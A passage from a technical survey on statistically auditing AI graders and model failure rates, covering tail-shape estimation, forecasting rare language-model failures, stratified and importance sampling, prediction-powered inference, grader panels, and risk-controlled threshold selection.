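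Before the main runs, Zhou set rules for accepting a difference between two models. Their averages and CVaRs had to be practically equal, each needed at least 500 scores above the threshold, and the Pareto curve had to pass a goodness-of-fit test. The estimates of ξ also had to stay stable when the threshold moved slightly. Finally, the two estimates had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

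With 30,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs barely changed its estimated ξ, and the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. A pilot with 2,000 prompts had suggested a large effect, with ξ rising from 0.69 to 0.97, and the curves passed the goodness-of-fit test. But the pilot had only 100 scores above its threshold, so the difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26 and could easily have been due to chance.

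Even the larger estimates were misleading. At the 95th percentile, ξ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2 across the four models, which suggests very heavy tails. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimate of 1.21 would imply an infinite CVaR, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. The scores were clustered near their maximum, and three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum. At the 99th percentile, all four fits passed, and the estimates of ξ ranged from −0.18 to 0.00.

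Zhou calls this light tail the true one, but a tail's shape depends on the scale used to measure the loss. The logarithm of a power-law loss, for instance, has an exponential tail. If the loss is a score from 0 to 1, it already has a maximum, and an auditor doesn't need ξ to bound the CVaR.

The choice of threshold produced another false finding. On the logit scale, with the threshold at the 97th percentile, one pair of models passed every test except the one for stability, with a difference of 0.139. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. Across a wider range of thresholds, each model's estimate varied with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, so a researcher who reported only the 97th percentile would have presented noise as a real difference between the models.

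Zhou also calculated how much data it takes to detect a difference in ξ with 80 per cent probability when both tails are roughly exponential:

| Difference in ξ | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These are minimum figures for a standard test. In simulations, Zhou's stricter rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46 per cent of the time, and reached 80 per cent at a difference of about 0.15. The required numbers also grow with (1 + ξ)², so they are about 3.6 times as high at ξ = 0.9 as at ξ = 0. With 10,000 expert labels for each grader, the smallest difference the company could detect would be about 0.18 at best.

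No pair of models met all the conditions, but this is weak evidence that tail shapes are the same. Only one pair had similar enough averages and CVaRs to compare, and its difference in ξ was 0.095, just under the 0.10 threshold. Zhou chose the 99th percentile for this comparison after seeing the fits, and 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 scores above it, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. The study gives much stronger evidence that false differences arise easily.

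A Pareto curve can also fit poorly when the loss has no maximum. Zhou rescored the completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit, and the curve didn't fit for any model. The highest scores came from fragments of code, website boilerplate and other unusual text, which don't form one smooth tail.

### Severity among models with equal error rates

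*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Wang gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions, and other language models graded each answer's severity from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Wang summarised each model by a slope, borrowed from earthquake research, that measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but slopes whose confidence intervals didn't overlap.

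DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, for example, both erred on 58.6 per cent of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. One extra point of severity therefore makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B. Users have good reason to care about this difference, which the error rate does not show.

But the slope is the decay rate of an exponential curve, not ξ, which is 0 for every exponential tail regardless of its rate. Wang calculates the slope as 0.434 / (m̄ − m₀ + 0.25), where m̄ is the average severity of errors at or above a cut-off m₀. With the cut-off fixed, the slope contains the same information as that average. Wang therefore shows that models with equal error rates can differ in how bad their errors are, while Zhou asked whether tail shape adds anything once the average and CVaR are known, so the two results are compatible.

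The count of 85 pairs may also be unreliable. Wang attributes it to human scoring and finds only 31 pairs using the language models' scores. But the human raters scored only 519 answers, about 35 from each of 15 models. Those models form only 105 pairs, and 35 answers give a slope only to within about a third, so these ratings alone could hardly distinguish the two models in 85 of the pairs. The count of 31 has a clearer basis, but it ranges from 7 to 58 depending on how Wang combines the scores of the two language models that graded each answer. Merging the nine severity levels into five almost completely changes the ranking of models by slope.

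An auditor can get the useful part of Wang's finding from the average severity of errors and the CVaR, without fitting a curve. Wang's own extrapolations support leaving the curve out. Curves fitted to errors on easy questions predicted the number of severe errors on hard questions to within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and underestimated it for 17.

### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

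Extrapolation may work better when the auditor can measure how close each case comes to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a prompt makes a model misbehave as this measure. For some behaviours, the researchers estimated this probability by sampling many replies to each prompt and counting the harmful ones (Anthropic, *Forecasting rare behaviors*). A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of a harmful reply will usually look safe in a single test, but its estimated probability still provides information about the tail.

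The method converts each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and ranks the prompts. It then fits a straight line to the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends it. Suppose the line passes through −2 for the worst prompt in 100 and −1.5 for the worst in 1,000, or probabilities of 0.06 and 1.1 per cent. The extended line then gives −1 for the worst in 10,000 and −0.5 for the worst in 100,000, or about 7 and 19 per cent. Fitting a straight line on this scale amounts to assuming ξ = 0 for the converted scores.

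*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that scores on evaluation prompts reliably predicted the risk from the worst unseen prompt. The test used 30 per cent of its 7,725 prompts for evaluation and 70 per cent for deployment, so it extrapolated to a set only 2.3 times as large. The prompts consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If paraphrases of one query fell on both sides of the split, the unseen prompts were more like the evaluation prompts than they would be in real use.

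Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, had much worse results with the straight-line method on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the other 2,050. They find that random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, but that it becomes too low if the tail is heavier than exponential or if the evaluation misses a rare, risky kind of prompt. The toxic prompts show that an auditor can't count on overestimation, the safer error, which an earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described as typical.

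Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Kim and colleagues instead used importance sampling, on arithmetic problems. Wu and Hilton (2025) found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling worked better on small models than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the models' internal scores, and that both worked better than plain sampling.

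None of these forecasts is an upper confidence bound. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates as a possible addition, and they don't study changes in the kind of prompt between evaluation and deployment.

An auditor could adapt the method to a grader by running the grader many times on each labelled violation and recording how often it passes the violation. This needs no extra expert labels, and it might reveal violations that the grader caught only by luck. But the company's sample contains only about 100 violations, and the month contains 10,000. If 1 violation in 1,000 is of a kind that the grader always passes, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them, while the month contains about ten. A line fitted to a sample with none of them would describe only the other violations.

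## Getting a tighter bound from fewer human labels

In a random sample of 10,000 outputs, most of the human labels go to outputs that a second model could have correctly classified as harmless. An auditor can try to avoid this waste by sampling more heavily where failures seem likely, or by adding the second model's scores to the human labels. Both methods can make an estimate of the failure rate more precise. But when the sample contains no failures, neither can improve on the ordinary bound unless the auditor makes an assumption about the failures the second model misses.

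### Labelling more of the suspicious outputs

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the outputs into groups, samples each group at random, and combines the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. (Choosing outputs by an automated verdict causes bias only if the analysis ignores how the auditor chose them.) If group h contains a share Wₕ of all outputs and a share pₕ of the group fails, the overall failure rate is

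p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Suppose the company runs a second model over the month's 1,000,000 outputs, and that model flags 50,000 of them, or 5 per cent, as possible severe false passes. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 flagged outputs. The auditor instead labels 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged outputs and finds no failures in either group.

With an error probability of δ/2 for each group, the bound on each group's failure rate is ln(40)/5,000, or 0.00074. The combined bound is 0.05 × 0.00074 + 0.95 × 0.00074, which is also 0.00074. An ordinary random sample with the same total number of clean labels gives 0.0003. Dividing by β = 0.05 gives CVaR bounds of 0.015 for the two groups combined and 0.006 for the ordinary sample.

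Part of the increase comes from splitting δ, which the auditor can avoid by treating the two groups together. If the auditor takes nₕ labels from group h, the chance that both groups are clean is about e^(−n₁p₁ − n₂p₂). At δ = 0.05, the result therefore rules out any pair of rates for which n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ is above about 3. The overall rate is highest if all the failures are in the group with the largest ratio of Wₕ to nₕ, so the bound is

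3 × the largest Wₕ/nₕ.

For the unflagged group this is 3 × 0.95 / 5,000 = 0.00057, still nearly double the ordinary bound of 0.0003, because the group contains 95 per cent of the outputs but received only half of the labels. No other allocation can do better than 0.0003. The shares add up to 1 and the labels to 10,000, so in at least one group the share divided by the number of labels must be 1/10,000 or more.

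Stratified sampling is more useful for estimating a failure rate when the second model is good at finding failures. Suppose the grader makes 400 severe false passes a month, a rate of 0.0004, and the second model flags 360 of them.

| Flagged and unflagged labels | Standard error of the estimated rate | Bound if no label is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 9,500, as in a random sample | 0.00020 | 0.00030 |
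| 2,000 and 8,000 | 0.00012 | 0.00036 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.00011 | 0.00057 |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 0.00020 | 0.0028 |

With an equal split, the estimate is as precise as one from about 36,000 random labels. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. Here, that means labelling about 4,100 flagged outputs. The auditor doesn't know those standard deviations in advance. Labelling 2,000 flagged outputs is safer, because it achieves most of the gain in precision and raises the clean-sample bound by only a fifth.

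A more precise estimate doesn't always give a tighter bound. With an equal split, the auditor would typically find 36 failures among the flagged outputs and none among the unflagged ones. Separate exact bounds for the two groups add up to 0.0012, compared with 0.00092 for a random sample with four failures. The unflagged group contributes 0.0007 of the 0.0012, even though the auditor would find no failures there.

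An auditor can safely skip outputs whose loss is known without a label. If only false passes count, every output that the grader failed has a loss of 0. If the grader fails 40 per cent of outputs, the auditor can use all 10,000 labels on the other 60 per cent. A sample with no false passes then gives a bound of 0.6 × 0.0003, or 0.00018. The company gains little from this because its grader passes nearly everything.

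### Importance sampling and the weight P/Q

Importance sampling extends the same idea to individual outputs. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing output x in an ordinary random sample, and Q(x) the probability of drawing it from a distribution that favours suspicious outputs. The auditor draws from Q and multiplies each loss by the weight P/Q:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Lᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

If the auditor draws an output ten times as often as usual, its loss counts for a tenth. On average, the estimate equals the true average loss, because Q cancels:

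Σ Q(x) × L(x) P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) L(x).

This requires Q to give every output that might fail some chance of selection. With the equal split above, flagged outputs have a weight of 0.1 and unflagged ones a weight of 1.9. One unflagged failure therefore changes the estimate as much as 19 flagged ones. The same weights work for CVaR if the auditor fixes a threshold w in advance and applies the weights to (L − w)+.

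Weighted estimates become unreliable when Q is very small. Suppose the second model is so sure about one kind of output that the auditor draws it 1,000 times less often than usual. Most samples will contain none of these outputs, so if some of these outputs are failures, the estimates from those samples will be too low. When a sample does include one of these failures, its weight of 1,000 adds 0.1 to the estimated failure rate.

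The usual remedy is defensive sampling, which mixes the original distribution into the targeted one and draws from λP + (1 − λ)Q. This mixture is never smaller than λP, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. The auditor can then use the bounds for losses with a maximum, with b/λ in place of b.

The largest weight also determines the bound for a clean sample. If failures make up a share p of all outputs, their share of the distribution that the auditor samples from is at least p divided by the largest weight. The bound is therefore 3/n times the largest weight. The equal split gives 1.9 × 0.0003 = 0.00057, as before. Defensive sampling with λ = 0.1 guarantees only 0.003, ten times the ordinary bound, because if Q never selects the kind of output that fails, only the 1,000 or so labels drawn from P can reveal the failures.

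### Learning where failures occur

The auditor still needs a good Q, and rare failures provide little data for building one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The typical humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 attempts. The researchers therefore trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose the starting conditions for tests of the final version.

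In the median case, the predictor found a failure with 198 times fewer attempts than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The savings were much smaller for estimating a failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Estimation took 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

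Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure under some conditions, an estimate of the failure rate from a limited sample will often be too low. They suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their method also assumes that weaker and stronger versions of a system fail in related ways. An auditor could similarly train a predictor on the mistakes of last year's grader, but it might miss new kinds of mistakes in this year's.

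Kim and colleagues built their targeted distribution from the model's failures. They tested three models on nine templates for mathematical word problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. They took the majority vote of several runs as a model's answer to each problem. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7.

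They found such patterns with the cross-entropy method, starting by sampling all versions of a problem equally. After each batch, they calculated how often each name or number appeared among the failures, weighting each failure by P/Q, and moved the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten batches, they mixed in the original distribution and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling.

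The 156-fold saving came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one template with 16 votes per answer. With four votes on the same template, the saving was only 1.06-fold, and with eight it was 2.75-fold. More votes remove random errors and leave the systematic ones, which are easier to target. Across all other combinations of model and template, the largest saving was about 17-fold, and some saved almost nothing. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the 156-fold saving to 83-fold.

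These figures leave out nine of the 27 combinations because the researchers saw no failures in them. An auditor of a good grader is also likely to see no failures in the first batch. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a first batch of 1,000 expert labels would have a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If a batch contains no failures, the cross-entropy method leaves the sampling distribution unchanged.

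For combinations without failures, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053 per cent, the limit for a million independent trials without a failure at their confidence level. But they produced the trials by resampling stored answers, which can't reveal kinds of failure absent from those answers. Their intervals for the other combinations rely on a normal approximation. They kept only settings in which 98 to 100 per cent of the nominal 99 per cent intervals contained the true rate. They checked this using a very precise estimate of that rate, which an auditor would not have.

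### Allocating labels to estimate CVaR

The best allocation for estimating an average loss may be a poor one for estimating CVaR. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies this for multi-step processes, such as a language model that answers a question and then repeatedly reviews its answer. The paper assumes that an evaluator can run each step separately instead of running the whole process every time.

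The method first runs each step a few times as a pilot to estimate how much a single result from that step would change the final CVaR, and how much this effect varies between results. It then allocates the remaining runs across steps in proportion to the standard deviation of each step's effect. This is Neyman's rule with the effect on CVaR in place of the loss. In one example, ten steps occur equally often and have the same average and variance, but only one has an uncertain effect on the tail. Putting nearly all the runs on that step gives a tenth of the mean squared error of an equal split.

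An auditor with several groups of outputs can apply the same rule to (L − w)+, with w near the VaR. A group whose losses vary a lot but always stay below w needs few labels, while a group with losses on both sides of w needs more.

The method's weak point is the pilot, which may miss a rare but serious result and then assign too few runs to the step that produced it. When six language models answered and reviewed multiple-choice questions, the basic method had 1.38 and 1.77 times the mean squared error of an equal split for two of the models. Averaging the basic method's allocation with one based on how often the process reaches each step reduced the error to between 6 and 9 per cent of that of an equal split for all six models.

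Bourigault and colleagues also prove that targeting the tail doesn't help when failures are rarer than the tail fraction, because CVaR is then a rescaled average. In their tests on financial questions, where failures were often that rare, an allocation based on the average did better in 15 of 16 settings. The same reasoning applies to the company's pass/fail grader, which errs on fewer than 5 per cent of outputs. The paper's guarantees for the method concern the mean squared error as the budget grows without limit, so they don't provide an upper confidence bound for 10,000 labels.

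### Prediction-powered inference

An auditor can also keep the random sample and use a cheap model to predict the loss on every output. The average prediction over all 1,000,000 outputs has almost no sampling error, but it may be badly biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the bias on the labelled outputs and corrects for it:

estimate = average of f over all outputs + average of (L − f) over labelled outputs.

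Here f is the predicted loss and L is the loss according to the expert label. Because the labelled outputs are a random sample, the correction is right on average even if the predictions are very poor, although poor predictions make the estimate noisier.

The variance of the estimate is approximately the variance of L − f divided by the number of labels. If optimally scaled predictions explain a share R² of the variance in losses, the auditor needs only a fraction 1 − R² of the labels to reach the same precision. An R² of 0.5 would halve the number of labels needed.

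For rare failures, R² is usually tiny. The second model in the example flagged 360 of the 400 severe false passes, but also 49,640 outputs that weren't. Its flags explain only 0.6 per cent of the variance, which saves about 60 labels out of 10,000. When the auditor used the same flags to decide which outputs to label, they were worth about 26,000 extra labels. If the auditor treated each flag as a predicted loss of 1 without rescaling, the standard error would be about 11 times as large as with no predictions.

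*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found similarly small gains with real graders. It compared 33 grader set-ups with 4,501 ratings from workers who judged AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. After calibration, the best set-up explained 8.5 per cent of the variance in the ratings, which could reduce the standard error by at most 4.3 per cent. The most successful version of prediction-powered inference had effects ranging from a 4 per cent reduction in the standard error to a 2 per cent increase. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance may come from disagreement between workers.

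Lyu and Thompson also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A company that uses a strong grader on a weaker model could do better, at least for common errors.

Another approach works backwards from the cheap model's error rates. If it flags a share TPR of true failures and a share FPR of other outputs, and the failure rate is θ, it flags

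FPR + (TPR − FPR) θ

of all outputs. The auditor can estimate TPR and FPR from the labels and solve for θ. In the example, FPR is about 5 per cent, and 10,000 labels estimate it with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. This alone produces an error of about 0.26 points in θ, six times the true failure rate of 0.04 per cent.

Shen and colleagues reduce such errors by estimating all three rates together and limiting TPR and FPR to ranges that the labels support. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with other methods that don't divide the outputs into groups. Grouping the outputs by the grader's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the strongest alternative. But the method reduces variance by introducing some bias, so it doesn't give an upper bound that holds with a stated probability.

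### Calibrating the cheap score

A grader that scores replies from 1 to 10 may rank them sensibly even though its 7 means something different from an expert's 7. Calibration uses the labelled outputs to replace each raw score with the average score experts gave outputs with that raw score. A common method, isotonic regression, requires only that a higher raw score never becomes a lower calibrated one.

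Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested calibration on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with responses from five systems. When they used a cheap grader's raw scores, the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not contain the true average in any of 50 repetitions. Those intervals accounted for sampling error but not for the grader's bias, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. They then calibrated the scores, corrected the remaining bias, and included the calibration's uncertainty in the intervals. About 95 per cent of the new intervals contained the true average.

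With reference labels on only 5 per cent of the prompts, the method ranked 99 per cent of system pairs correctly and cost 14 times less than labelling everything. At that point, about 90 per cent of the remaining variance came from the calibration, so adding reference labels would have helped far more than running the cheap grader on more outputs.

The reference labels in this study, however, came from GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much as the cheap grader. The result shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but human labels may be harder to predict. The study also tested only estimates of average quality, not of rare failures. Even for averages, the calibration was wrong for a fifth, deliberately unhelpful system.

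Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid collecting new responses by applying importance weights to one system's stored responses. Even with stabilised weights, this put only 47 per cent of pairs in the right order. The effective sample size, a standard check, looked good at over 80 per cent. It shows whether a few large weights dominate the sample, but can't detect that the stored responses contain hardly any of the kind a new system would write.

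### Calibrating the average and calibrating the tail

Scores that are right on average can still give the wrong share of outputs beyond a cut-off. Workers in Lyu and Thompson's data rated responses from 1 to 9, and they gave 61.1 per cent of them a 7 or higher, which meant acceptable without edits. By the automated graders' raw scores, that share ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent, depending on the set-up.

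Calibration brought each grader's average score to within 0.003 points of the workers' average for every set-up that had scored nearly all the responses. But when Lyu and Thompson counted the responses with a calibrated score of at least 7, the resulting share was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the scores directly to the probability that a worker would accept the response reduced the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 percentage points.

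The first method fails because a calibrated score is an average, and averages vary less than the individual ratings behind them. Suppose half of the responses with a certain raw score have a worker rating of 5 and the other half have a rating of 8. They all get a calibrated score of 6.5, so the auditor would count none of them as acceptable, although half are.

The same problem makes CVaR look too low. For any threshold w, the amount by which an average loss exceeds w is at most the average amount by which the individual losses exceed it. So the CVaR of perfectly calibrated average losses can't be higher than the true CVaR, and is usually lower. For example, the grader in an earlier example, whose scores had a CVaR of 0.5, had an average loss of 0.1675. If the cheap score contained no information about the loss, calibration would predict a loss of 0.1675 for every output, and the CVaR of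 these predictions would also be 0.1675, about a third of the true value.

An auditor who wants to use automated scores to estimate CVaR should therefore choose w in advance and calibrate the scores to predict (L − w)+. Prediction-powered inference can then use the labelled outputs to correct the average prediction. As with estimating an average loss, the gain in precision depends on how much of the variance in (L − w)+ the scores explain.

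A small error in the overall share is weak evidence that the scores are useful. Lyu and Thompson got an equally small error by ignoring the graders and predicting the same acceptance probability for every response, which was the share that workers had accepted in the labelled data. An auditor should check whether adding the scores gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone.

### Panels of graders

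The case for skipping human labels on outputs where several graders agree depends on how independent the graders' errors are. Suppose nine graders are each right 80 per cent of the time, so that each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by 4. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict multiplies the odds by 4⁹, or about 262,000.

Graders that share training data or instructions tend to make the same mistakes, so the ninth vote adds much less information than the first. The design effect for clustered samples gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of 0.44, nine graders are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent votes, which together multiply the odds by 16. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number above 2.3.

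This formula describes typical errors, and a panel can be even less reliable on rare ones. Suppose each of the nine graders misses 20 per cent of violations. If the misses were independent, all nine would miss the same violation about once in 2 million. But if 1 per cent of violations use a disguise that every grader misses, the panel will unanimously pass at least 100 of every 10,000 violations, which could be a single month's total. The graders' agreement rate can't distinguish these two cases.

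Correlated graders can still be worth combining. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared large panels with smaller ones of only the most accurate graders. On four benchmarks where graders choose the better of two responses, the full panels gave better probabilities after calibration on labelled data. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 graders gave an average log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Weak graders can help because their disagreement marks difficult cases. A grader that is right only 30 per cent of the time is also as informative as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, if we know from the labels to reverse its verdicts.

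Li's theory assumes that graders err independently given the right answer, and shared blind spots violate that assumption. The full panel still had an advantage in a test that removed graders from the same model family, but Li expects little gain when the extra graders mostly repeat the others. The benchmarks contained 350 to 2,985 pairs, and Li limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. The study therefore provides no evidence that a panel can be trusted to err less than once in 1,000 cases.

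In an audit, a panel of graders is most useful for dividing outputs into groups. Suppose all nine graders pass 900,000 of the month's outputs, and at least one grader fails each of the other 100,000. The auditor can label somewhat more of the 100,000 than a random sample would include, to learn about the failures that at least one grader notices. But the 900,000 still need most of the labels. If only 1,000 of them are labeled and no failures are found, the bound on the overall failure rate can't be lower than 0.0027, which is nine times the bound from a random sample of 10,000 with no failures.

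## Choosing which verdicts to send to human review

A company can let some of a grader's verdicts stand and have people decide the rest, instead of accepting or rejecting the grader as a whole. Many graders can supply a confidence score with each verdict, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "pass". Verdicts with scores above a threshold stand, and the others go to a person. The company can use a bound to choose the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the verdicts that stand is below a fixed limit.

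The choice is difficult because human review takes time. Even if 90 per cent of the verdicts are accepted without review, people must read 100,000 outputs a month, ten times as many as the auditor can label. The company therefore wants the loosest threshold that meets the limit.

### Calibrating a threshold

Suppose the limit applies to the error rate among the verdicts that stand. The auditor can find a threshold in five steps:

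1. Draw a random sample of outputs, get reference labels for them, and record the grader's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Before looking at the labels, fix the limit, δ and a list of thresholds, ordered from strictest to loosest.
3. At the first threshold, count the sampled verdicts that stand and the errors among them.
4. Compute the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate from these two counts.
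5. If the bound is within the limit, repeat steps 3 and 4 at the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, people read everything.

The binomial bound applies because the sampled outputs above a fixed threshold are a random sample of all outputs above it. With an error limit of 5 per cent and δ = 0.05, a threshold with 9,000 sampled verdicts above it passes with up to about 415 errors among them. A threshold with fewer than 59 above it can't pass even if none are wrong, so the list of thresholds should start with one that has several hundred above it.

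An auditor who instead tests 100 thresholds separately and takes the loosest one that passes may pick one that passed by luck, as can happen when choosing the best of several graders. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of N bad thresholds passes is 1 − (1 − δ)^N (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). For 100 tests with δ = 0.05, this is 99.4 per cent. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the real chance is lower but can still be well above 5 per cent. A Bonferroni correction would restore the guarantee but raise the minimum number of error-free verdicts needed from 59 to 149.

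*Learn then Test* (2021) proves that if the auditor tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full δ, however long the list is. The auditor can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

This argument works for any order, even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens. A poor order only makes the auditor stop too early, so people read more outputs than necessary. The auditor can also start from several points on the list, dividing δ among them, so that one early failure doesn't end the whole search.

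### Prompt Risk Control

Developers can use the same kind of rule to choose between versions of a system. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies it to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The method computes an upper bound on each candidate prompt's risk and keeps the prompts whose bound is within the limit. The risk can be the average loss, the VaR, the CVaR or a measure of how unevenly losses fall across users. Because the guarantee covers all the remaining prompts at once, the developer can use the same data to pick the most helpful of them.

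In the main test, Flan-T5 answered 3,500 questions from a dataset of helpful and harmful requests under 20 candidate prompts. The toxicity classifier Detoxify scored each answer, and a second model scored its helpfulness. The limit was a toxicity of 0.05 at the 92.5th percentile, with δ = 0.05. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on new questions. With that prompt, Flan-T5's answer at the 92.5th percentile suggested a bomb to someone who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. The prompt that the method selected met the limit, and Flan-T5 refused the same request when using it.

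A limit on the VaR leaves the worst 7.5 per cent of answers unrestricted, so a developer who worries about them should limit the CVaR instead. Zollo and colleagues also warn that their bounds guarantee nothing for any individual user. For a grader audit, the larger problem is that the losses in this test came from Detoxify. The bound applies to that classifier's scores, and people might judge the same answers quite differently.

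### Conformal Tail Risk Control

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) set a threshold on a machine's score to limit the tail of the human scores. Higher means worse on both scores. For each prompt in the calibration sample, a language model writes a set of responses, and people score all of them. At a threshold λ, the system keeps only the responses with a machine score below λ. The loss for that prompt is the worst human score among the responses it keeps, or 0 if none remain and the system declines to answer.

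Suppose a prompt has three responses with machine scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and human scores of 0, 0.7 and 0.2. The loss is the worst human score among the responses the system keeps, so it is 0 at λ = 0.2 and 0.7 at λ = 0.5. It is still 0.7 at λ = 0.8, where the system also keeps the third response, which is fairly harmless although the machine scored it worst. Raising λ can only add responses, so the loss never falls, and the risk is monotonic in λ even if the machine's scores are poor. The system can release any response it keeps, because none has a human score worse than the loss.

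The method can limit any weighted average of the quantiles of the loss,

R = ∫ F⁻¹(p) dψ(p),

where F⁻¹(p) is the loss at quantile p, and ψ gives each quantile a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights on all quantiles give the average loss, and putting all the weight on one quantile gives the VaR. Equal weights on the quantiles above 1 − β, with none below, give the CVaR.

To estimate R, Chen and colleagues sort the losses in the sample and take a weighted sum of them. Statisticians call an estimate of this form an L-statistic. For CVaR it is the usual estimate Ĉ. In large samples an L-statistic is approximately normal, which gives the upper bound

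Ĉ + z σ̂/√n, with σ̂² = Var(max(Lᵢ, v̂)) / β².

Here v̂ is the sample VaR, Var is the sample variance, and z is 1.645 at δ = 0.05. The system uses the largest λ such that this bound is within the limit at λ and at every smaller value.

The theorem for this bound is asymptotic, despite the finite-sample guarantees promised in the paper's introduction. The probability of meeting the limit approaches at least 1 − δ as the sample grows, but the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular sample size. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum and a continuous distribution. The paper includes two alternatives that hold at every sample size. One uses the DKW inequality, and the other uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which gives a band around the distribution that is narrower in the tails. Both are looser than the L-statistic bound because they cover every weighting of the quantiles at once.

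The difference matters for a grader that rarely fails. The L-statistic bound on CVaR is 0 for result A and about 0.0085 for result B, whereas the exact binomial method gives 0.006 and 0.018. With 0/1 losses and few failures, the L-statistic bound equals the Wald bound divided by β, so it is too low equally often. An auditor should use it only if the tail contains many non-zero losses. Otherwise, the auditor can run the same threshold search with one of the bounds that hold for every sample size.

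### Tests of the method

Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 40 responses to each with the open model Llama 2 7B. Detoxify, rather than people, supplied the "human" scores, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the version. They used 6,000 prompts to set the threshold and 4,000 to test it, with CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35 for the worst 50, 25 and 10 per cent of prompts.

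The average CVaR on the test prompts was below the limit with all three bounds. It was closest to the limit with the L-statistic bound, so the system had to discard the fewest responses. This bound's advantage grew as the tail shrank, as expected from the DKW margin. With 6,000 prompts, that margin adds at most 0.035 to the CVaR of the worst half but up to 0.175 to that of the worst tenth, which is more than the strictest limit. The system also discarded fewer responses when the machine scores correlated better with the "human" ones.

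These tests can't confirm that the method fails at most 5 per cent of the time, because the researchers repeated them only 15 times for the L-statistic. A method that fails 10 per cent of the time would have about a 20 per cent chance of getting through 15 repetitions without a failure. The tests also used Detoxify on both sides, so they don't show how well the method works with real human scores, which are noisier.

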